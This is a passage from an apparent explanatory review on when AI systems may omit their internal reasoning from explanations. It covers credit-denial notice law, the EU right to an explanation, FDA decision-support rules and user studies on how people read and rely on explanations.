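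Babic and colleagues agree with this wherever it works, and still favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions. But they say it often doesn't work for images, text and other data with very many variables, because an equally accurate simple model may be hard to find and in some cases may not exist. They add that the developers of leading models ordinarily don't want to replace them with simpler ones, though that preference doesn't justify keeping the complex models.

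The reply applies to only part of the laundry app. Nobody has a short formula for identifying wool from a photo's pixels, but a rule of one or two lines can turn "wool" into washing advice, so an opaque network would be hard to defend for that second step. Separating the steps doesn't always reduce accuracy. On knee x-rays, the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues were at least as accurate as an ordinary network.

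If the garment still has a legible care label, the developers could also have the system ask the owner what it says instead of using the photo. This would be more accurate and easier to explain. The case for an opaque model is weaker still for loans, whose inputs are often a few dozen numbers such as income and existing debts. A lender that leaves out the model's reasoning because the model is too complex should be able to show that it tried a simpler one. Babic and colleagues also note that some models are opaque only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. Complexity doesn't justify leaving out the reasoning in those cases.

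### Controls instead of narrative

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to justifications and accounts of internal reasoning alike if all the user gets is text. On their view, a system is explainable if people can act on it, see what changes, and use this to check and correct it. They illustrate this with an invented clinic that decides whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses the score

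*s* = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause),

where each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. (Troponin is a protein in the blood that can indicate heart damage.) Patients with a score of 2 or more get the fast appointment.

A nurse enters an abnormal ECG for a patient over 65 whose troponin result hasn't arrived. The score is 1.5, so the patient has to wait. When the result comes back raised, she changes the troponin entry from 0 to 1 and the score rises to 2.5. A doctor asks why the advice changed, and she answers, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated." Her answer is exactly right, because those two items alone reach the threshold and removing either one would put the patient below it.

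The clinic later tries a chatbot. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal. Pafla and colleagues describe this question as a request for "dependable coupling, not more narrative". The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the fast appointment. When the result does change, so do the recommendation and the reasons, but the staff have no fixed rule to check them against.

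The clinic's score also shows that a control can reveal a fault. The nurse had to enter 0 for a test that was still pending, so the score treated a missing result as normal, which could be dangerous for someone with chest pain. Staff can see the entry, notice the problem and demand a third option for pending tests, whereas a fluent paragraph might have hidden it.

Pafla and colleagues don't recommend describing the model's internals. They argue that researchers who translate a large network into readable concepts have to supply many of those concepts themselves, and may then mistake them for the network's own. They also note that a leading method for tracing a language model's computation gives interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts. This is another reason to leave internal reasoning out, but Pafla and colleagues say designers must replace it with something better.

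The laundry app could have a button that lets the owner change "wool" to "acrylic" and see the new advice. If the app computes its advice from the attributes, the owner can learn more from trying this than from reading a longer explanation. The button can't show what made the app predict "wool", but a second control could help by letting the owner cover part of the photo and run the prediction again. If "wool" disappears when they cover the label, they have evidence that the prediction depended on the label, without reading any account of the model's reasoning.

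Pafla and colleagues argue from imagined scenes and earlier research, and don't test their proposal on users. Pressing a button also takes effort, and someone who just wants to wash a jumper may never do it. The button would still be available to reviewers and to anyone who suspected the advice was wrong.

### Candid and concealing omissions

Suppose two companies' apps show the same text: "Looks like wool (82%). Wool can shrink in warm water, so wash it by hand, cold." The first company tested its app on jumpers with and without brand labels and found it equally accurate on both. It leaves out how the app recognises wool because it doesn't know the details and has no reason to think users need them. The second company ran the same test, found that its app often fails when there is no brand label, and released the text anyway. The text is true in both apps, but the second company is hiding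 a fact that would change what some users do.

Leaving the reasoning out is therefore candid only under certain conditions:

- The app computes its advice from the attributes and the rule that it prints, or else the text doesn't suggest that it does.
- The text doesn't hint at how the app recognised the attribute. If a user asks, the app replies that it can't say, and doesn't make something up.
- The developers have looked for shortcuts and, in decisions about people, for the influence of traits such as race. They fix what they can, and warn users about any remaining fault that could affect them.
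- Someone other than the developers can examine more than the text if the decision is important enough.

Leaving out the model's reasoning conceals something if the company chose the reason it gives for the advice because that reason would sound acceptable. A laundry app might recommend a special wool detergent with the explanation that "wool needs gentle care" when the real cause is that the app's maker earns a commission on each bottle. The omission also conceals something if the company blames the model's complexity after rejecting a readable model that worked just as well.

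A company that hasn't checked whether its model's advice has a bad cause isn't hiding anything it knows, but it can't offer its explanation as evidence that nothing is wrong. That may be tolerable for advice on washing a jumper. But someone applying for a loan or a job may need to know the cause to challenge the decision, and a company that has avoided finding out shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

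## When does the law require the actual reasons for a decision?

The law requires or encourages companies to explain the causes of some decisions. A US lender that refuses someone credit has to state its actual reasons, and people in the European Union have a similar right when a company makes an automated decision about them. US rules on medical software reward developers who let doctors check the basis of a recommendation. An explanation that gives attributes, confidence and a rule can largely satisfy all three, but only if the system works the way the explanation implies. These rules don't cover laundry advice, so the main example here is a loan.

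### Refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant why. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" (quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*). It isn't enough to write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

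The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

The notice can be very short. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without adding that it was too short. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to their ability to repay a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

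Regulation B therefore doesn't require a confidence figure or a rule, both of which the jumper text includes. It is stricter about the attributes, which must be the ones that led to the refusal. Even a sensible justification doesn't comply if its reasons played no part in the decision.

The CFPB also requires the reasons to come from the stage at which the application was refused. If the lender refuses someone because of an automatic score, the reasons must come from that score, but if the application passes and an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from the employee's review. The lender also can't just list the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, because those explain the score and not the refusal. By the same logic, a lender couldn't have a language model read the file after the refusal and write a suitable reason, unless that reason matched what the lender had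 actually scored or considered.

The CFPB once applied these rules explicitly to algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex models. Under a second circular, issued in 2023, lenders can't simply use the checklist on the CFPB's sample forms if the reasons listed there don't reflect the actual reason, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023).

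The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars explained an existing duty, and the withdrawal left the regulation and its official interpretation in place. Shanklin and colleagues note that a rule from April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. That rule didn't change the notice requirements or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same duty as before, although the CFPB has withdrawn its clearest statement that complexity is no excuse.

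### A true reason that didn't count

Suppose a freelance translator applies to an invented lender for a loan. One of the lender's models reads her bank statements and predicts "irregular income" with a confidence of 0.91. A separate model calculates her risk by adding up points for the answers on her application form. The lender refuses anyone with 50 points or more, and she gets 58. Applicants whom the lender only just accepts have an average of 46, so she has 12 points more than they do:

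| Factor | Her application | Points above the average for narrowly accepted applicants | Her total if only this factor were average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of car | 15 years | 11 | 47 |
| Recent credit applications | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Regularity of income | Irregular | 0 | 58 |

The refusal letter reads: "Irregular income (91%). People with irregular incomes can find fixed repayments difficult." Her income is irregular, the confidence may be well calibrated, and the general statement is reasonable. But the model that calculated her risk didn't use the regularity of her income. If she took a salaried job and applied again, she would still get 58 points and another refusal. She would have got 47 points and the loan if her car had been of average age.

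The letter doesn't comply with Regulation B because it gives a factor that the scoring system didn't score and omits the principal factor that it did score. The lender can't defend the letter by showing that the translator's income is irregular, because the reasons have to describe what the lender scored. Giving "age of automobile" as the reason would have complied, even without a percentage or an explanation of why old cars matter.

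Even if irregular income had added 1 point, making it a factor actually scored, the letter would still be inadequate because the lender left out the car.

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for these notices in the legislative history, and the translator's letter defeats both. The first is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. A lender that could cite any true and harmless attribute could use "irregular income" to hide a refusal based on the applicant's religion. The second is to help applicants see where they fell short and correct mistakes. If the lender had recorded the car's age as 15 years instead of 5, the translator would have no reason to check it.

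The lender could also comply by changing the system so that it computes the refusal from "irregular income" and other named attributes, as a concept bottleneck model would. The letter could then truthfully name the attributes that mattered most. The case is harder if the prediction is wrong, for example because the translator's employer splits her steady salary between two accounts. "Irregular income" would then accurately describe what the system scored but not the applicant. The CFPB's wording seems to allow this, since it concerns the factors scored, and she would at least know what to dispute. Leakage would be a more serious problem, because if the score for irregular income also carried information about where she lives, the letter would no longer accurately describe the factor.

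### Choosing the principal reasons

The translator's principal reason is easy to find because her points are added together. When factors interact inside a model, the lender needs a procedure for ranking them. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure as a case study to see whether a legal setting can resolve choices that the word "faithful" leaves open.

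The procedure has four steps:

1. It groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name. For example, several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. It chooses an approved reference profile to compare with the refused applicant.
3. It calculates a Shapley value for each factor's contribution to the predicted risk, with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. It names the *k* factors with the largest values.

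Picking the *k* largest values gives the same result as picking the notice with the highest average value, so the procedure implicitly ranks every possible notice of that length. Shanklin and colleagues show that a measure of faithfulness would produce exactly the same ranking:

Faith(*N*) = Corr( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* replaced), |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k* ).

Here *s* is the log-odds of default, so a higher value means more risk. *N* is the set of factors in the notice, and *D* is a group of factors changed from the applicant's values to the reference values. The first quantity is how much *s* falls after that change, and the second is the share of the notice's factors that are in *D*. A notice ranks highly if *s* tends to fall further when *D* contains more of the notice's factors. A group's weight depends on its size. With four factors, each group of one or three gets twice the weight of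 each group of two.

A lender that uses this formula makes choices it might never notice. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the rules on credit notices support two of them, the reference profile and how the weights treat factors that act together.

The reference can change the letter completely. Suppose another applicant uses 60% of their credit card limit and has a credit history of 4 years. The model adds 0.5 risk points for each percentage point of the limit in use and 3 points for each year by which the credit history falls short of the reference:

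| Reference profile | Limit in use | Credit history | Points for card use | Points for credit history | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly accepted applicant | 40% | 5 years | 10 | 3 | Card use |
| Very strong applicant | 20% | 15 years | 20 | 33 | Credit history |

If the narrowly accepted profile has 46 points, this applicant has 59. Reducing card use to 40% would bring the total down to 49, which is just low enough to get the loan. A letter based on the very strong applicant would instead name credit history, which the applicant can't improve quickly. One more year of it would still leave them with 56 points, which is too many.

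Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference close to the standard for approval. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the applicant needs to know where it fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but the example given uses a favourable profile, with each predictor set at its 75th percentile.

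Their argument for preferring the nearby reference is convincing, but it doesn't make the alternatives unlawful. The CFPB's other example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and lenders may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example.

The rules are less helpful when factors act together. Because the Shapley formula divides a joint effect between two factors, a notice may omit both, even when correcting either would help the applicant most. Dividing the effect avoids counting the same points twice. But if one of the factors is an error in the applicant's file, a notice that omits both gives the applicant no reason to check it.

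Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it would fail when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty. Changing only one would leave the penalty in place, so both would be ranked as having no effect, as with wool and dark dye in the cold-water rule.

Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons, but it doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect, and the notice doesn't have to quantify how much each factor contributed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who defends the Shapley ranking has to explain why a fair division of the score should decide what applicants learn. They leave the procedure's other choices, such as the use of a correlation, for later work. The requirement to give the actual reasons therefore rules out the translator's letter, but two careful lenders could still send different letters about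 identical refusals and each plausibly claim to have complied.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

When a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

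A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal was evidently the opposite. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough, and another Austrian court later asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

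The Court held that CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the company's system doesn't excuse it from explaining this. In a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that she must be able to understand how the company used that data.

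The right doesn't generally include the algorithm itself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice said that sending someone a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not satisfy the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cited EU guidelines under which companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different data.

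For the translator, such an explanation might be: "If your car had been of average age, we would have approved the loan." The lender can check this by rerunning its model, without knowing anything about the model's internal reasoning. The actual letter would also fail in Europe if the lender made the decision automatically, because irregular income wasn't part of the procedure it applied. In CK's case, which involved a similar mismatch, the Court said the company has to explain how it reached its real assessment if that differed from the one it had shown her.

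An attribute-based explanation could meet much of this standard if the lender computes its decision from the attributes, because the printed rule is then part of the procedure the lender actually applied. The explanation would probably also need to include the source of the attributes, since "Irregular income (91%)" doesn't reveal that the lender had read the applicant's bank statements. The Court also noted that the GDPR covers personal data that a company generates itself, and that the right of access exists partly so people can check their data. A prediction about someone's income is presumably personal data of this kind, so the salaried translator with two bank accounts would have a way to find and challenge the mistake.

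The judgment leaves open how much a lender must explain about how a neural network gets from bank statements to "irregular income". The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse suggests that naming the attribute isn't always enough. But its approval of explanations of how different data would have changed the result suggests that the lender needn't describe the network's computation. A cautious lender could alter the statements, record when the prediction changes, and tell applicants what it found.

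A trade secret doesn't remove the right. A company that claims one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The person may therefore receive only a short text, but the authority or court can examine the information it is based on.

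Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if an employee made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

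This wording does not require a lender to disclose the algorithm or explain the model's internal reasoning. A lender could probably comply by stating the attributes and the rule that decided the case, and what the system and the employee each did. The translator's letter would still be inadequate, because it misstates a main element of the decision.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this postponed the date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the Omnibus postponed only certain obligations and categories of system. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems,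 which suggests that it applies from December 2027. But it gives individuals a right rather than setting a technical requirement for the system, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. An applicant in late 2026 would have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Advice that a clinician can check

US law on medical software uses an incentive. Software that helps doctors make decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and contains recommendations that aren't legally binding. The criteria themselves come from a statute:

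- The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they treat a patient.

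The fourth criterion comes close to asking for an attribute-based explanation. In a graphic for the previous (2022) edition of the guidance, the FDA said the software should provide plain-language descriptions of its purpose, medical inputs and underlying algorithm, along with relevant facts about the patient and anything else known or unknown that the professional should consider. The National Law Review describes similar expectations in the 2026 edition, including an account of the software's limitations and how its developers validated it.

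Suppose a program takes a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments. The FDA uses a program like this as an example of an acceptable kind of recommendation. The doctor can check the diagnosis in the patient's notes, read the guideline behind the ranking, and disagree with either. The diagnosis corresponds to "wool" and the guideline to the washing rule, while the validation results show how far to trust the program. The doctor doesn't need an account of any hidden computation to decide whether the first treatment is right.

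The explanation still has to match how the program produced the recommendation. If a neural network ranked the treatments and a separate component printed a guideline beside them, the doctor could judge whether the treatments were sensible, but would not be reviewing the basis of the recommendation.

The first criterion restricts where the attributes can come from. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, provided that the software meets the other conditions and a professional reviews and finalises the draft. If the software also analyses the image to produce those findings, it remains a device. In the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, predicting bone spurs from an x-ray is a device function, but software that only applied a rule to a radiologist's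 list of findings might avoid device regulation.

A separate program can supply the findings, however. The FDA generally accepts results from legally marketed devices as medical information if the devices are used as labelled. One company could therefore seek clearance for a model that detects bone spurs, and another could write an unregulated program that takes the result and recommends a next step. The FDA expects the doctor to review the second program's rule and inputs. For the step from the image to the attribute, the FDA relies on device regulation, which is a stronger safeguard than any statement about what the model detected.

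The FDA has changed how it treats probabilities. The 2022 graphic listed risk scores and disease probabilities among the outputs that made software a device. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test, if the program meets the other criteria. A program that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is still a device.

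The FDA's 24-hour limit is meant to leave time for checking. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved its restriction on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth because software for such decisions may not allow independent review. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". The invented clinic's chest-pain score, which decides who sees a heart specialist the same day, might well fail the fourth criterion. Its formula is completely transparent, but a nurse may have to act before anyone can review it.

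The exemption also depends on who receives the advice. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, even if it shows them the same findings and guideline it would show a doctor.

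## How do people read these explanations, and do they decide better with them?

An explanation that leaves out the model's reasoning can still mislead people who don't notice the omission. Someone who reads "Wool (82%)" may assume the app recognised the ribbed knit, although nothing on the screen supports this. Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that people make such assumptions easily, and that explanations they find helpful often don't improve their decisions.

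### Questions the explanation can't answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the information they want. They trained a neural network on six facts about each credit applicant and presented its output as a score for the chance that a bank would raise the applicant's credit card limit. In interviews, nine people with no training in machine learning looked at three explanations of a score of 31 for an applicant called Alex:

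- a feature-importance chart, which showed how much each fact had contributed to the score (calculated with SHAP)
- a counterfactual, which showed the smallest set of changes that would have led to a better result
- what-if curves, which showed how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same

The researchers asked the same four questions for each explanation: which three facts had the biggest impact, whether a particular fact counted for or against Alex, whether the score would rise or fall if that fact's value increased, and what Alex could change to get a score of 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four.

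Participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed and worked one out from their own assumptions. All nine used the what-if curves to rank the facts by importance. One reasoned that the on-time payment rate had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". A steep curve shows that the score would change a lot if the payment rate changed, but not how much Alex's current rate contributed to the score of 31. Seven participants assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important. Four took a negative contribution in the importance chart as a guide to how the score would respond if that fact changed, which the chart doesn't show.

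Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when people need to know hidden details of how it works to tell whether a conclusion is valid. (This is unrelated to leakage in concept bottleneck models.) An explanation can be leaky for one question but not for another.

Showing people more explanations didn't reliably correct their mistakes. When participants next saw all three explanations together, which covered every question, they tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive and either used the others to confirm what they already believed or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people why their original conclusion was unsupported. One participant read about feature importance but still insisted on using the what-if curves to determine which features were important.

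The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either importance charts or what-if curves for two applicants, under one of three conditions:

- Baseline: the explanation came with a brief note on what it communicates.
- Scope disclosure: participants also questioned a chatbot. If a question went beyond the explanation, the chatbot told them why the explanation couldn't answer it.
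- Explanation Navigator: the chatbot did the same, but then also presented another explanation that could answer the question.

Afterwards, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanations contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and this is how often people chose it:

| Explanation | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Explanation Navigator |
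|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| What-if curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Scope disclosure improved people's recognition of unsupported conclusions by 21 percentage points for the importance charts and 18 for the curves. The complementary explanation added another 16 and 26 points. All four improvements were statistically significant. People also got better at the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. For the importance charts, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with scope disclosure and 80.4% with the full system.

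Some of the gain over the baseline may have come from practice. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 in the baseline. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because people spent about as long with each. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the unsupported conclusions.

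An earlier experiment with 200 people suggests that people can misread even simple explanations (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*). The two types of explanation that people understood best, one of which was feature importance, were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

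Neither experiment tested predicted attributes with a confidence figure and an advice rule, so applying the results to the jumper text is an inference. The evidence suggests that being very easy to read is a reason for concern about this text. Users might conclude that the app recognised the knit, that it will recognise their other wool jumper, or that the washing advice has an 82% chance of being right. But the text has fewer technical details to misunderstand than a SHAP chart, so the problem could be smaller.

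### Reasons without information

People may also trust a system more because it gives a reason, even an empty one. A laundry app could print "We recommend a cold wash because our system has analysed your photo", which has the form of an explanation but contains nothing the user didn't already know. Researchers call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo in medicine.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave users of a food recommendation system no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. They found that placebic explanations could produce levels of trust similar to real ones. However, the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Eiband and colleagues accordingly claim only that the effect may exist.

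Later evidence is less straightforward. In a different experiment, *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful. Participants used an AI's prediction to help them decide whether a song was a winner or a loser in the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who received none, and participants in general tended to go with their own intuition. This may be because an explanation gives people something specific to disagree with, particularly on a subject like pop songs.

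An explanation that makes little sense to people can also lower their opinion of a system that works well. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that were either meaningful to humans or not. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it perform.

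A company that chose explanations by measuring trust might therefore prefer a false one about the ribbed knit to a true one about the brand label, so researchers also need to measure what people decide.

### Following advice when it's right

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it's right and rejecting it when it's wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

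To measure reliance, researchers often use the sequence that Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describe as the judge-advisor system. A person makes a first judgment, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgment. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

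Suppose someone thinks a second-hand jumper is worth £20, an app suggests £40, and they settle on £35. They moved £15 of the £20 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.75, where 0 means ignoring the app and 1 means adopting its estimate. This figure doesn't show whether they relied on the app appropriately. If the jumper later sells for £40, they should have moved further, and if it sells for £20, they shouldn't have moved at all. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can instead compare how often people follow right and wrong advice.

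Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used measures of this kind in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its output. The model predicted the same price for each apartment in every condition, so only the presentation differed.

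People who could see the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped, and they gave its advice about as much weight as people who used an eight-feature model without seeing its formula. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were also less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

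Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

The laundry app's printed rule works like the visible formula, but it covers only the step from "wool" to cold water. It can help users predict what the app would recommend for cotton, but it may not help them notice that "wool" is wrong. Users might be more likely to catch that mistake if the app separately warned them that the photo was too dark, or asked them what they thought the fibre was before it answered.

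### Stated certainty and type of explanation

Displayed confidence and explanations usually appear together, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which of them affects decisions. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did this for fact-checking. (The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study as a chapter.)

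The researchers gave 208 people eight claims with a language model's verdict on each. One was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, which the model judged false with 31% certainty. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They could also open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one type of explanation:

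- Verdict: the text described which parts of the documents had most affected the verdict.
- Uncertainty: the text described which agreements and conflicts in the documents had raised or lowered the model's certainty.
- None: the text only restated the verdict and the certainty.

The last condition resembles the first part of the jumper text, because it gave a prediction and a confidence figure without any account of the model's reasoning. This is how often people used the AI's prediction:

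| Type of explanation | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the three groups weren't statistically significant. The type of explanation also had no significant effect on people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, or on their trust in the system.

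People used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, compared with 46.5% when it was below. Higher certainty also made them slightly more confident in their own decisions. But relying on the certainty figure couldn't have helped them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the model was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants had no way of knowing this.

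The evidence about certainty is weaker than the evidence about types of explanation. Different groups saw different explanations of the same claims, but each claim had only one certainty figure, which came from the model. Claims with low certainty may also have had more confusing documents, and people may have reacted to the documents instead of the figure. A cleaner experiment would show the same claim with 31% certainty to some people and 81% to others.

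People in the two groups with longer explanations rated them as more helpful (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5, against 3.3). But 83% of people without a longer explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Leaving out the account of reasoning didn't measurably harm decisions in this experiment, and it seems to have encouraged people to check the evidence themselves. That may depend on having something to check, such as a care label.

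The explanations may also have given people a false impression of the model. The verdict texts opened with a statement that they listed the parts of the evidence with the most impact on the AI's verdict, but the researchers had produced them by prompting the model for explanations and lightly editing its answers. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The participant may have spotted a real contradiction between the explanation and the documents, but that doesn't show that the faulty logic in the text led to the model's verdict.

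*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which analysed when people accept an AI's answer while working with it to answer questions, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what matters. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The two studies may disagree because their tasks were different. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone could open the evidence, so an explanation that pointed to it added less.

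### More persuaded, but no more accurate

Other recent experiments also find that explanations have little or no effect on accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially when they saw the AI's answer, to 49.8%, but didn't improve further with the explanation, although their confidence increased. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have done better to follow it more often. (The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.)

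Explanations can also make people more likely to follow AI advice that is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with several kinds of explanation written by a language model. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation, but it fits Hong and Roth's finding that a language model's self-explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate.

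Explanations don't always make people more confident or more likely to agree with an AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without an explanation and 56.6% with a fairness explanation. Neither agreement nor confidence differed significantly. As its title indicates, the paper reports that the explanations made decisions fairer, which agreement rates don't measure.

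People's confidence in their decisions is also hard to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found almost the same average confidence with explanations (5.75) as without them (5.69). But more confident people accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions, so their confidence may have reflected their own expertise rather than trust in the system. A company that asks laundry users "How confident are you?" could easily mistake confidence in their own expertise for trust in the system.

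Advice can raise confidence even without an explanation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive advice from ChatGPT became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

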